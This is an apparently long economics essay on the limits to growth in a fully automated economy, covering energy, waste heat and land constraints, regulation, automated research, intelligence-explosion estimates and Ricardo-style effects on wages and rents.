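Robots do not need food, but they and the factories that make them need energy. Depletion has a much larger effect on energy than on metals, because metals stay in use for decades while oil is gone once someone burns it. People had extracted about 1,570 billion barrels of oil by the end of 2024, and companies could recover about 1,500 billion more.

Binder concludes that building an economy four times as large would largely exhaust the oil. His more detailed figures imply that the oil would last only until the economy was roughly three times its present size, because doubling the capital stock would take 700 to 1,000 billion barrels. This assumes that industry keeps using oil as it does today. Another commenter pointed out that chemical plants can already make liquid fuel from coal and gas, although they would have to expand enormously.

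Natural gas could support an economy eight to ten times as large as today's, and coal a much larger one. Climate change would be a more serious obstacle than supply. The world now warms by about 0.2°C a decade, mostly because of fossil fuels. An economy that burned ten times as much would warm it by about 0.2°C a year.

If the automated economy gave up fossil fuels, it would grow more slowly. With all power from nuclear plants, the growth rate falls from 0.79 to 0.50 a year. With solar panels and four hours of battery storage, it falls to 0.45, so the economy doubles in about a year and a half. Both lower rates use costs projected for 2030. A commenter objected, and Binder agreed, that four hours of storage would not keep factories running through the night, so the solar figure is too high for an economy powered only by solar.

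The fourth part of the series calculates how long each industry's capital takes to produce enough to replace itself. Machine-tool makers need about a month. Electricity from today's solar panels needs 1.6 years, by far the longest of any industry, and this slows the growth of all the others. Other constraints also limit growth. Before the switch to solar power, the model gives growth of 1.15 a year, and free energy would raise this only to about 1.5.

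Replacing oil with solar panels is like moving to worse land, because each unit of energy requires more capital. But an economy makes this move only once. After that, each new panel costs no more than the last as long as sunny sites are available, whereas Ricardo's farmers had to farm worse land each time they expanded.

Binder also designed a solar system for the fastest possible growth. Most of the material in a present-day panel protects it for 25 years, which is unnecessary if the number of panels doubles every few months. The design instead uses a thin plastic film that lasts for one year. Including storage and the factories that make the parts, such a system could double in 10 days if the power is used on the spot, or in 16 days if power lines carry it 1,000 kilometres. This limit applies only to energy production, and it depends on a kind of solar cell that nobody yet makes on a large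 scale. Robots and chips have longer supply chains and would probably take longer to double. Building enough of these panels to supply around five times the world's present energy use would exhaust known reserves of caesium and iodine, though seawater contains plenty of iodine and other cells might not need caesium.

### Construction delays and other objections

As with chip factories, construction delays matter more the faster the economy grows. On average, a machine or beam waits about half the construction period before it is used, because builders install some parts at the end. With a five-week wait for equipment, the growth rate falls from 0.79 to 0.66 if the wait for buildings is six months, to 0.59 if it is one year and to 0.48 if it is two years. The shorter waits are possible for some projects. Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in 168 days, although most factories take one to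 two years.

Chips are a harder case. A commenter on the first part thought that doubling advanced chip production every year might be the main obstacle to fast growth. Binder replied that chips are a small part of the capital required, and that an economy can make up for long delays by building a larger chip industry. But he acknowledged that a chip shortage might not show up in the model, because it groups chips into a broader industry. He also said that replacing workers might take 1,000 times as much compute as he assumed, which would slow growth considerably until AI became cheaper to run. Averages across industries are weak evidence here because so few companies can make the most advanced chips.

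Another commenter asked who would buy so many goods, since nobody needs a new car every other day. Other readers answered that factories can produce for other factories, and that spending on an arms race between rival states has no obvious limit. These answers explain how production could keep growing without more consumers, but not why the people who controlled the machines would want it to. Physical output could stop growing because people had enough.

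Someone who reposted *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), Fin Moorhouse's interview with Binder, commented that the calculations show an industrial explosion is possible but "say very little about its likelihood". That is a fair reading, because the von Neumann rate is the fastest growth that given production methods allow, so it does not predict how fast anyone will choose to expand.

### Which doubling times are measured?

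Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar reached similar figures by a simpler method in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which they call a rough research note. In the first of their three stages, AI systems direct human workers, which might raise physical output about tenfold. In the second, robots take over the physical work and build more robots. In the third, machines built at the scale of atoms reproduce even faster.

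The estimate for the first stage multiplies three guesses together. Better instructions might double the output of each worker, better organisation might triple the output of each firm, and former office workers might double the number of people doing manual work. Data on how much workers and firms differ give some support to the first two guesses, but nobody has shown that AI could bring average workers and firms up to the level of the best. Davidson and Hadshar give no data for the third.

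The doubling times for machines also vary in how much evidence supports them.

| What doubles | Doubling time | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The world's robots, most recently | 6 years | Measured |
| Solar panels, smartphones and electric cars at times of high demand | About 2 years | Measured |
| Capital in American manufacturing, if all its output became new capital | About 2 years | Calculated from official data |
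| Robots, once machines do all the work | About 1 year | Estimate |
| Robots after much better technology | Days or weeks | Conjecture |

The two-year figure for manufacturing comes from dividing one year's production by the value of the capital used. In 2022 American manufacturers added value equal to 48 percent of their buildings and equipment. Davidson and Hadshar reduce the doubling time to about a year mainly because they expect AI managers to make factories two to four times as productive. Binder's calculation supports their one-year estimate without assuming that productivity gain, because it covers the whole supply chain and includes production at night. But the two estimates are not fully independent, since both use American government data on capital and assume that robots can do everything workers do.

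For the final stage, Davidson and Hadshar draw on animal population growth. Fruit fly populations can double in days, and rat populations in about six weeks. These examples show that complicated things can reproduce quickly, but animals don't have to make steel or computer chips. An engineer commenting on the third part of Binder's series suggested that building smaller machines would be a less exotic way to speed up growth. Many industrial processes run five times as fast at a fifth of the size, and the engineer estimated a doubling time of about five weeks for a miniature machine shop.

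Davidson and Hadshar also estimate that the Earth could support 100 trillion robots, or about 12,000 for every living person, if 5 percent of the sunlight that reaches the planet powered them and each used 100 watts, like a human body. Reaching that number from the fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots built so far would take 30 doublings. The factories that make and maintain the robots would also need energy, which would reduce the number of robots.

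### The limits set by sunlight and heat

People use about 18 terawatts of power, counting all fuels (a terawatt is a trillion watts). About 94,000 terawatts of sunlight reach the Earth's surface, roughly 5,200 times as much. Human energy use would equal the sunlight at the surface after slightly more than twelve doublings. This would take nearly 300 years if energy use grew by 3 percent a year, and about 12 years if it doubled every year. Davidson and Hadshar use a sunlight figure about twice as high because they count the light arriving at the top of the atmosphere, and clouds and air reflect or absorb nearly half of it.

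No economy could get that far, because people and plants need sunlight too, and panels convert only part of it into electricity. According to Binder, covering all the world's land with the fast-growth panels would supply about 6,000 terawatts, which is 330 times today's use, or a little over eight doublings.

Waste heat becomes a problem even earlier. Almost all the energy people use ends up as heat, whether it drives a motor or runs a computer. Today's 18 terawatts, spread over the planet, add 0.035 watts per square metre. Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air adds about 4 watts per square metre and would eventually warm the planet by about 3°C, or roughly 0.8°C for each watt per square metre. At that rate, waste heat now warms the Earth by only about 0.03°C, but the warming grows in proportion to energy use.

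| Energy use compared with today | Time at 3% growth | Time at one doubling a year | Land needed if solar panels supplied it all | Eventual warming if none of it came from the sun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 78 years | 3.3 years | 3% | 0.3°C |
| 100 times | 156 years | 6.6 years | 30% | 3°C |
| 1,000 times | 234 years | 10 years | 300% | More than 10°C |

The last column applies to nuclear fission, fusion and fossil fuels, and leaves out the effect of carbon dioxide. At a hundred times today's energy use, waste heat alone would cause about as much warming as doubling the carbon dioxide in the air. The oceans take decades to warm, so an economy that doubled every year could pass this point before most of the warming had happened.

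Solar panels partly avoid this limit because the ground would have turned most of the same sunlight into heat anyway. They add heat only where they are darker than the surface they cover. Suppose bright desert sand reflects 35 percent of sunlight and a panel reflects 10 percent. Where sunlight averages 200 watts per square metre, each square metre of panel absorbs 50 watts more than the sand did and delivers about 40 watts of electricity, so the added heat roughly equals the energy supplied. Panels over dark soil or water add much less heat.

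Solar power reaches a different limit, land, at about the same point. Supplying a hundred times today's energy use would require panels on 30 percent of all land, nearly as much as the world now uses for crops and grazing. Land would then be scarce in almost the way Ricardo described, because solar plants would compete with farms for it. Floating panels or industry in space could raise this limit, but they would need more materials and transport per unit of energy.

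The first seven doublings would take longer than seven years, because today's economy would have to reorganise first. If the first two doublings take as long as in Binder's simulations and later ones happen at the maximum rate, energy use would reach a hundred times today's level about 12 years after full automation. If people consumed half of output, reaching that level would take about 17 years. Giving up fossil fuels would add several more years.

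### How much can output grow without more energy?

The growth rate of output is the growth rate of energy use plus the growth rate of output per unit of energy. Once energy use stops rising, output can grow only as fast as output per unit of energy. In recent decades the world economy has produced 1 to 2 percent more per unit of energy each year. At 1.5 percent, output would double every 47 years, which is slower than it grows today. To keep growing at 20 percent a year with constant energy use, an economy would have to double its output per unit of energy every four years.

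This cannot continue for long in the production of basic materials. The laws of chemistry set a minimum energy for making iron or aluminium from ore. Binder notes that the best plants already use only about twice that minimum, and that decades of effort have hardly improved them. Recycling takes less energy than smelting ore, but a growing stock of buildings and machines always needs some new metal.

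Other kinds of output can still become much more energy-efficient, as the enormous fall in the energy needed for each computation shows. A better medicine or film may take no more energy to produce than a worse one. So the value of output could keep rising after its physical quantity had stopped growing, as long as people were willing to accept better medicines and films in place of more buildings and travel. If they were not, a growing share of income would go to energy, and growth would slow to the pace at which the most energy-intensive products improved. Binder's calculations measure physical output, so they do not apply to this later growth in value.

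### Limits set by people

Laws and local opposition could stop an automated economy long before heat or a shortage of land did if permits were refused, but delays alone would only slow its growth. In the simple model of construction delays, g = 0.79e^(−gT), where g is the growth rate and T is the delay in years. If every piece of new capital took an extra ten years to approve, g would fall to about 0.16, and the economy would still double every four or five years. Slow approval therefore greatly reduces growth of 80 percent a year, but it cannot by itself bring growth down to today's level.

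A cap on the land or energy that industry may use has the same effect as a fixed factor. Suppose governments let solar farms cover no more than 1 percent of the world's land, an area about the size of Mongolia. Those farms could supply about 60 terawatts, a little over three times the energy people use now. An economy that relied on them would reach the cap in less than two doublings, while the physical limit would still be more than six doublings away. Nuclear plants need far less land, but people living near a proposed site often oppose them too.

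Some minerals are already scarce for legal rather than geological reasons. Binder reports that the Clarion-Clipperton Zone, part of the Pacific seabed, contains more nickel and cobalt than all known reserves on land. Nobody had mined the deep sea commercially by 2025, because the international authority in charge had not agreed on rules. Lithium supply also depends more on permits for new mines than on how much lithium there is.

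The fastest growth rates in Binder's series exclude such obstacles, because the third part assumes that AI eliminates regulatory delay. Elsewhere Binder argues that regulation could slow an industrial explosion but would probably not prevent one. If one American state banned automated factories, companies would build them in another, and if one country banned them, its rivals would gain. If economies doubled every year, a country with a two-year head start would produce four times as much as its competitor.

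This argument is stronger for factories than for mines, power lines and solar farms. A company can choose among many sites for a factory, but a power line has to cross particular people's land, and neighbours who would bear the noise and disruption may not care how much their country gains. Competition also takes time to work. If a country with 1 percent of the world's industry were the only one to allow full automation, and its industry doubled every year, it would need almost seven years to match the world's present industrial output. It would also have to find room at home for the power stations, or persuade other countries to sell it energy.

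## Can AI discover new technology fast enough to offset scarcity?

Automated research could stay ahead of scarcity for a long time, provided that land and other scarce inputs keep earning a small share of income. This holds even if ideas keep getting harder to find at the same rate as in the past. The evidence does not settle whether AI could also set off an acceleration by improving its own software without more chips. Research that has to wait for physical tests will probably speed up least, and this includes much of the research on saving land, minerals and energy.

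### Why each improvement takes more research

Ricardo expected better machinery to interrupt the fall of profits only occasionally. Improvements kept coming, partly because a growing number of people worked on them. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) treats growth as the number of researchers multiplied by their average productivity, and measures both for a range of industries, products and firms. The paper estimates the number of researchers by dividing research spending by the wage of highly skilled workers. In nearly every case, research effort had risen substantially while research productivity had fallen sharply.

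Their best-known case is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. Chipmakers needed 18 times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971 to keep up that pace. Crawford explains that early engineers could make progress by mechanising manual steps, while their successors have to deal with the random behaviour of individual atoms. Researchers also have to study longer to reach the frontier of their field.

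Economists describe this with an equation for the growth rate of technology:

g_A = c A^(−b) R^m

Here R is research effort and c is a constant. The exponent m measures how much progress speeds up as research effort increases. If m is 0.5, four times as many researchers double the pace, because some of them duplicate each other's work. The parameter b measures how quickly improvements get harder as technology advances. If b is 1, the same researchers improve a technology half as fast, in percentage terms, once it is twice as advanced.

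Technology grows at a steady rate only if research effort grows just fast enough to make up for harder ideas. This requires m g_R = b g_A, or

m/b = g_A / g_R

The ratio m/b can therefore be estimated by dividing the growth rate of technology by the growth rate of research effort. In semiconductors, research effort rose 18-fold over 43 years, or 6.7 percent a year, while the number of transistors on a chip doubled every two years, or 35 percent a year, so the ratio is about 5. For the economy as a whole, Trammell and Korinek report an estimate from Bloom and colleagues of about one third.

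The number of transistors on a chip rose about three-million-fold while research effort rose 18-fold. The figure of 5 may overstate how productive chip research was, because it includes any progress that chipmakers owed to discoveries in other industries.

Crawford points out that growth need not stagnate as ideas get harder to find. Ideas have been getting harder to find since the Stone Age, yet growth has sped up over most of history because researchers became more numerous and their tools improved. In the equation, too, growth need not stagnate as long as R keeps growing.

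### When machines do the research

Suppose that machines take over research but production still needs people. Output is then roughly proportional to A times the number of workers, and research effort grows along with output, as it did when research depended on data from work. The threshold is therefore the same. Growth sustains itself only if m is at least b, and it accelerates if m is larger. If m is one third of b, growth fades unless the number of workers keeps rising.

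Technological progress could still be fast for a while. Trammell and Korinek cite an estimate that the human brain performs about 10^15 operations a second. If AI software were as efficient as the brain, Nvidia's chips of early 2026 could have run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world. That capacity had been doubling every ten months. At that pace, it would grow a thousandfold in just over eight years. With a ratio of one third, a thousandfold increase in research effort would make technology ten times as productive by the time progress had slowed to its old rate.

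The condition for lasting growth is much easier to meet if machines do the production as well. In the model with land, output is A K^a W^(1−a). Capital keeps pace with output in the long run, so K grows in proportion to A^(1/(1−a)). If research effort is proportional to capital, then

g_A = c A^(m/(1−a) − b)

and growth accelerates whenever

m/b > 1−a

The right-hand side is the share of income that goes to inputs nobody can make. In an economy where scarce labour and land earn two thirds of income, the ratio for research would have to exceed 0.67, and the discouraging whole-economy estimate of one third falls short. If machines replaced labour and land earned 5 percent, the ratio would only have to exceed 0.05, and the same estimate is more than six times that. The fixed-factor formula g_A/(1−a) gave steady growth because it took technical progress as given, but here higher output also pays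 for more research.

This result depends on land's share of income staying small. If the elasticity of substitution between land and other inputs is below one, land's share rises as machines multiply. With a ratio of one third, the acceleration ends once that share reaches a third. If the share starts at 5 percent, this happens when other inputs have become about 10 times as abundant relative to land if the elasticity is 0.5, or about 8,000 times if it is 0.8. After that, progress slows but does not stop.

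### Would AI researchers face the same diminishing returns?

The historical ratio comes from human researchers, and Trammell and Korinek give several reasons why machines might do better. As research expanded, it drew in people of lower average ability. Correcting for this raises the estimated ratio from one third to about three fifths, and a company that can copy its best AI researcher would avoid this decline in ability. It could also build one larger system instead of hiring more people, who can exchange ideas only slowly. Many inventions combine existing ideas, and a large system might consider combinations too big for any person to hold in mind.

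The strongest reason for doubt is that adding researchers may not speed up research much. A second team that writes the same paper adds nothing, whereas a second identical factory doubles output. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that standard growth models leave out limits on how much research people or machines can usefully do at the same time. No number of engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find, install and test improvements, usually over several rounds. Copies of one AI model also tend to make the same mistakes, and Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than an Einstein and a Bohr.

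In Trammell's model, progress is limited by whichever is scarcer, research effort or the means of dividing it up and combining the results. Better simulators and tools for coordinating AI agents would raise the second limit. The threshold for m and b is unchanged if these tools improve as fast as research effort grows, but if they improve more slowly, an acceleration takes longer or never starts. AI researchers may be much easier to coordinate than people, since they can share code and records without years of training, but nobody has measured how much easier. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same research problem for a fixed time, to find the group size at which additional agents mostly repeat each other's work.

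Some economists read the historical evidence differently. *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that research on any one product could get harder even if research in general does not. When a product becomes too difficult to improve, entrepreneurs may replace it with a new one that is easier to improve. On this account, growth has stayed steady despite many more researchers because they are spread over more products.

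In related models, lack of profit limits growth. An inventor earns a return only until someone else finds a better method, so if inventions came faster and faster, each would earn money for too short a time to be worth its cost. Automating research would not remove this limit, but the limit matters less for a company that improves AI systems for its own use, because the company also profits from whatever replaces its last invention.

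### Could software improve itself without more chips?

Much of the recent debate is about a narrower possibility, that AI research could speed itself up even if the number of chips and human researchers stayed constant. AI would find more efficient algorithms, the same chips could then run more AI researchers, and these would find still better algorithms. A runaway acceleration of this kind is called an *intelligence explosion*. It would need no new factories, so it could happen much faster than growth that relies on building machines.

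With chips held constant, the test is whether m/b for software research is above one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, lists published central estimates of 0.83 for computer chess, about 1.2 for computer vision and 1.89 for language models. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) concludes from similar figures that diminishing returns would not prevent an explosion once AI did all AI research, though it notes that the data are limited.

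Tadepalli does not assume full automation, and finds that two things have to improve quickly. AI must be able to do a growing share of research tasks, and each chip must get more work done on the tasks that AI can already do. If only the work per chip improves, the tasks left to humans limit the pace of research. Without gains in work per chip, a growing share of tasks spreads the same chips across more work.

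For work per chip, Tadepalli estimates that algorithms become about 2.5 times as efficient each year while the research staff of leading AI companies grows about 2.4-fold, giving a ratio of 1.07, barely above the threshold. For the share of tasks, the estimate uses tests by the research group METR, which measure how long a task takes a skilled person and whether AI can complete it. That ratio is 3.45, well above the threshold.

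Both figures are very uncertain, so Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with different plausible inputs, and 49 percent produced an explosion. Tadepalli warns against treating this as a probability, because the simulations only reflect how widely published estimates differ. The result depends most on how quickly algorithms become more efficient. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth produced an explosion, compared with 85 percent of those in the fastest fifth.

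Cunningham and colleagues look instead at how much each improvement in AI has helped researchers so far. They measure AI with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. By their estimate, progress would sustain itself if each additional point on the index made AI research at least 15 percent more productive. In a 2026 survey, Anthropic's staff reported that AI had made them about four times as productive. The company's models had gained 16 points over roughly the period in which staff came to rely on coding agents. That works out at 9 percent a point, which is below the threshold, and Cunningham and colleagues think even this is probably too high.

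The gap between 9 and 15 percent is uncertain. The 15 percent threshold assumes that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, but the estimates that Cunningham and colleagues collect for large models range from 2.5 to 10 times. With everything else the same, the threshold would be 18 percent at the low end of that range and 7 percent at the high end, below the survey's 9 percent. If research effort has lately grown faster than they assume, the threshold should be higher.

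### Research fields that help one another

AI could help to advance other fields besides software. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026), Davidson, Halperin and colleagues model an economy in which discoveries in one field speed up research in others. Suppose a 1 percent improvement in software speeds up software research by 0.6 percent and chip research by 0.5 percent, while a 1 percent improvement in chips speeds up chip research by 0.6 percent and software research by 0.5 percent. Progress in either field alone would slow down, because 0.6 is less than one. But if both improve by 1 percent, research in each speeds up by 0.6 plus 0.5, or 1.1 percent, and progress accelerates because 1.1 is more than one.

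Higher output also pays for more research, which adds to the effect. In a simulation by Davidson and colleagues based on recent trends in AI, automating all software research and only 5 percent of research elsewhere makes technology infinite within six years. No real technology can become infinite, so the six-year figure is mainly an estimate of how soon something outside the model would have to slow progress.

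Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* offers rough odds for three such loops, based on judgement rather than measurement. It gives about a 50 percent chance that better software could sustain an acceleration by itself, 65 percent for better chip designs and 80 percent for producing more chips. The loops it rates most likely to sustain themselves are also slower, because they have to wait for factories.

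### Do experiments need more compute than companies have?

AI researchers have to test their ideas, usually by training models, which takes compute. If compute and researchers are gross complements, a million AI researchers with a fixed number of chips would soon be waiting for results. An explosion would then require ideas to get easier to find as technology advanced. But if they did, a constant number of human researchers would already be enough to make progress accelerate, and the evidence on research effort suggests it isn't.

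Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over those years. If companies can easily substitute compute for labour, they should have used far more compute per employee as a result. They did, and the estimated elasticity is 2.58, which would make compute a minor obstacle.

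However, the largest models grew enormously over the same years. If a useful experiment has to be nearly as large as the latest model, the cost of one experiment rose faster than wages, even as each calculation got cheaper. When Whitfill and Wu allow for this, their estimate falls to about zero, which would mean that adding researchers achieves nothing without more experiments.

The data cannot show which version is right, because there are only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu also had to assume that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training its final models. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that about 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went on experiments and 10 percent on final training runs. Assuming the wrong ratio would not distort the elasticity if the true ratio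 had stayed constant, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it did.

Other evidence suggests that gains from better algorithms depend partly on having more compute. Tadepalli cites work by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, who retrained old model designs with and without particular inventions. They could account for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, but inventions that help equally at every scale contributed only about 2.6-fold. The rest came from changes whose benefits depend on how much compute a developer uses. If the supply of chips stopped growing, much of this progress might stop too.

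These findings weaken the case for explosive progress from software alone more than the case for automated research in general, because companies keep adding chips and can use them to run more experiments. Progress would then depend on how fast factories can expand, which over a decade is a much looser limit than land.

### What AI has added to research so far

AI agents have recently improved on the best known solutions to some optimisation problems, according to Cunningham and colleagues. This is weak evidence about diminishing returns because, under the research equation, a jump in effort produces a burst of discoveries even if b is large. A better test will be whether the pace of discovery continues once AI has solved the problems that suit it best.

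There are early signs that AI may not discover new technology fast enough to offset scarcity. Tom Cunningham and colleagues say many people have informally noticed that the gains run out quickly when AI works on algorithms alone. Cunningham and Manish Shetty compare this to picking apples. AI can reach apples only up to a certain height, and once those are gone, further progress needs people or a more capable AI.

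AI companies report that their own research is speeding up, but estimates of the speedup vary. Anthropic reported that its engineers each merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Its staff reported a fourfold gain in productivity, and technical workers whom METR surveyed reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Writing code is only part of research, and the reported gains are smaller for measures that cover more of the job.

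Other measures that Cunningham and colleagues collect have also risen. In Anthropic's comparison of decisions about AI research, Claude Mythos Preview outperformed human researchers 64 percent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 percent for Anthropic's 2025 models. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute used to run AI for coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

In the companies' published tests, AI models generally beat people who have 8 to 40 hours to work on an optimisation problem, but have low success rates on complex debugging problems. If research needs both kinds of work, its overall pace depends more on how well AI debugs than on how well it optimises.

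AI may also help more with thinking of hypotheses than with finding out which are true. Cunningham and colleagues cite a study by Chenglei Si and colleagues in which researchers rated AI's ideas for AI research highly compared with people's. Dhruv Trehan and Paras Chopra had AI attempt research by itself and found weaknesses both in how it judged what was worth studying and in how it carried out the work.

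If untested hypotheses pile up, the shortage of laboratories will be more like a shortage of chips than a shortage of land, because people can build more laboratories and robots could staff them. More laboratories would allow more tests at once but would not make each test faster.

### Progress that saves the scarce input

Faster research offsets scarcity only if it produces the right technology. Consider the case where machines have become 100 times as abundant in the economy with an elasticity of 0.5 and a land share that starts at 5 percent. Doubling the productivity of machines would then raise output by only 9 percent, while doubling the production each unit of land can support would raise it by 72 percent.

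Companies in such an economy would have good reason to look for inventions that save land, just as they concentrated on making labour more productive while labour was scarce. But a large reward does not guarantee that an invention is possible, and the returns to research vary widely between fields.

Chips are an encouraging case because their research ratio is high and more efficient chips reduce the energy that artificial labour needs. AI could also help find substitutes for rare materials, or energy sources that use less land.

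Other technologies have little room left to improve. Cunningham and colleagues note that a process running at 50 percent of its possible efficiency can improve only twofold, however much research goes into it. The best metal smelters already use only about twice the minimum energy that chemistry allows. A solar panel that turns 20 percent of sunlight into electricity could at most become five times as productive, and physical limits put the real maximum lower. Once a technology nears such a limit, b is effectively infinite, and further progress requires replacing the technology.

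Replacements take time to test. Engineers need to know whether a new alloy will crack or a new kind of solar cell will lose output after years of use, and simulations can shorten the testing only where the physics is well understood. Suppose a substitute for a scarce metal takes five years to develop and test. An economy that grows by 3 percent a year would be 16 percent larger when the substitute was ready, but one that doubled every year would be 32 times as large and might have run short of the metal long before.

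## How would rents and wages change if a scarce input became binding?

If machines could do people's work while some other input stayed in fixed supply, the rent on that input would rise, and wages would probably fall eventually. If other inputs could not easily replace it, its owners would also receive a growing share of income. Income shares therefore help show which input is limiting an economy's growth. In late 2026 labour's share of American business output is at a record low, but there is no sign that owners of land and natural resources are receiving the share that workers have lost.

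### Why Ricardo changed his mind about machines

In 1821 Ricardo added a chapter called *On Machinery* to the third edition of his *Principles*, and admitted that he had been wrong to believe that machinery benefited workers as well as everyone else. He had reasoned that if an invention let the same workers make four times as many stockings and people wanted only twice as many, some stocking makers would lose their jobs. But the capital that had paid them would still exist, and its owner would employ them to make something else.

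Ricardo wrote that he had been mistaken to assume that net and gross income rise together. Net income is the profit and rent left after wages. Gross income is everything the economy produces, and the number of people the economy can employ depends on gross income. Ricardo imagined a capitalist with £20,000 whose workers produce food and other necessities. One year the capitalist has half the workers build a machine instead.

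| | Before the machine | After the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Buildings, tools and machinery | £7,000 | £14,500 |
| Fund for paying wages | £13,000 | £5,500 |
| Goods produced in a year | £15,000 | £7,500 |
| Profit | £2,000 | £2,000 |

The capitalist is as rich as before and earns the same profit, but can pay only 42 percent as much in wages.

In another example, a farmer who employs a hundred men finds that he would get a larger crop if he fed horses the food that fifty of the men eat. Switching to horses benefits him at the men's expense. The economist Nassau Senior, in *Three Lectures on the Rate of Wages* (1830), accepted that machinery could lower the general level of wages in only two cases. The first, which was Ricardo's, is when building the machine takes workers away from producing the goods that workers consume. The second is when the machine uses up more of those goods than it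 produces.

Ricardo still thought it a mistake to discourage machinery. Inventions arrive gradually, and the cheaper goods they bring let capitalists save more, which in time restores the demand for labour. If a country kept machines out, capital would move abroad and employ nobody at home, whereas machines at home would at least need people to build and operate them.

Full automation would remove that last reassurance, as Ricardo recognised. In an 1821 letter quoted in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2024), he wrote that if machinery could do all the work of labour, "there would be no demand for labor". He also expected the scarcity of land to encourage automation, since rising wages would lead capitalists to put more of their savings into machines.

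### The handloom weavers

Acemoglu and Johnson think Ricardo changed his mind because of what was happening to cotton weavers. Spinning 100 pounds of cotton took more than 50,000 hours of work in the early eighteenth century, and machines had cut this to 300 hours by about 1795. Cheap yarn created well-paid work for weavers, who still used handlooms at home, so spinners who lost their jobs could take up weaving.

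Then factories began to install power looms. Britain had about 2,400 in 1813, 14,150 in 1820 and at least 100,000 by 1833. A handloom weaver's weekly earnings fell from 240 old pence in 1806 to 99 in 1820, and what those earnings could buy fell by more than half. Ricardo entered Parliament in 1819 and sat on its committee on poor relief, where he would have heard about low wages.

Power looms probably explain only part of the fall in weavers' pay before 1820. Handloom weavers still outnumbered the looms by about seventeen to one. Weaving was also easy to learn, and the number of weavers had grown from 184,000 to 240,000 since 1806, which would have lowered their pay even without machines. Few other industries were hiring, so weavers had little chance of finding better work.

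Historians disagree about wages in the rest of the economy. Acemoglu and Johnson compare estimates of the rise in average real wages between 1770 and 1833, which range from 8 to 40 percent depending on the wage and price figures used. Historians agree more widely that wages grew steadily from the mid or late 1830s.

Acemoglu and Johnson conclude that AI could raise output per worker without raising wages. Employers base pay on what one more worker would add, and a machine can reduce that amount even as it raises average output per worker. Automation helps workers if it leads other industries to hire more people, as when cheap yarn increased the demand for weavers, or if it comes with new tasks for people. Workers also need the power to bargain for a share of the gains. In Ricardo's Britain, fewer than one man in ten could vote and the law prevented workers from bargaining together. Acemoglu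 and Johnson regard the direction of technology as a choice, and warn against using AI mainly to replace or monitor workers.

This advice suits an economy where people are still better than machines at something. Trammell and Korinek point out that human abilities are finite, so machines that matched all of them could do any new task too. Wages would then depend on how the supply of other inputs changed.

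### Who gains when machines become workers

Korinek and Stiglitz (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment*, work through the consequences with a simple production function:

Y = F(K, H + M)

K is capital, H is human labour and M is machine labour. Adding H and M means that a machine worker is a perfect substitute for a person.

In the short run, machine labour moves income from workers to the owners of the inputs that labour needs. Suppose 100 people and 100 units of capital produce 100 units of output, and workers receive two thirds of it. If owners add 10 machine workers but no other capital, output rises to 106.6. The machines' owners receive 6.5, the human workers' pay falls from 66.7 to 64.6, and capital's income rises from 33.3 to 35.5. Korinek and Stiglitz prove that for a very small addition of machine labour, human workers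 lose exactly as much as the owners of capital gain.

High returns then encourage owners to build more capital. Once they have added 10 percent, each worker has as much equipment as at the start, and the wage returns to its old level. Trammell and Korinek compare the robots to immigrants with the same skills as the existing population, who leave wages unchanged once capital has grown in line with the workforce. If people can produce both capital and machine labour without limit, output grows as in the AK model. Human labour's share of income shrinks towards zero, but wages need not fall.

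Wages could still fall, because better robots can draw investment away from the tools that make people productive. In one of Trammell and Korinek's models, if the exponent on those tools is one third, wages rise only when the technology people work with improves more than half as fast as the robots.

The outlook for wages is much worse if production also needs an input that nobody can reproduce. Korinek and Stiglitz find that this input eventually limits growth, real wages fall, and the input's owners take all the gains. How far wages fall depends on how easily other inputs can replace the scarce one. The table gives wages and rents in units of output, using the general production function for land with an initial land share of 5 percent and constant technology.

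| Elasticity of substitution between land and other inputs | Wage with 10 times the other inputs | Wage with 100 times | Rent on the same land with 100 times | Land's share of income with 100 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 48% of today's | 3% of today's | 280 times today's | 84% |
| 0.8 | 83% | 60% | 190 times | 14% |
| 1 | 89% | 79% | 79 times | 5% |
| 1.5 | 95% | 92% | 20 times | 1% |

Wages fall and rents rise in every row, but landowners come to receive most of the income only in the top row. With an elasticity of one, a hundredfold increase in machines reduces the wage by about a fifth. Better technology could make up for that at first, but in the long run owners respond by building more machines until the return on another one is as low as savers will accept. Trammell and Korinek show that if machines are perfect substitutes for people and technology makes both more productive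 at the same rate, the wage then stagnates however much technology improves.

Workers can also lose as consumers. Korinek and Stiglitz note that people would still compete for well-placed land to live on even if every input to production were reproducible. A family that spent a third of its income on rent would have half as much left for everything else if its rent doubled and its pay stayed the same.

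Wages could rise despite scarce land if human work remained different from machine work, because abundant machines would then make it more valuable. Trammell and Korinek work out when this effect outweighs the crowding of machines onto the land. They assume that technology makes machines more productive but not people, and that land's share of income is constant. Their condition for rising wages can be written as

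ε < 1/v

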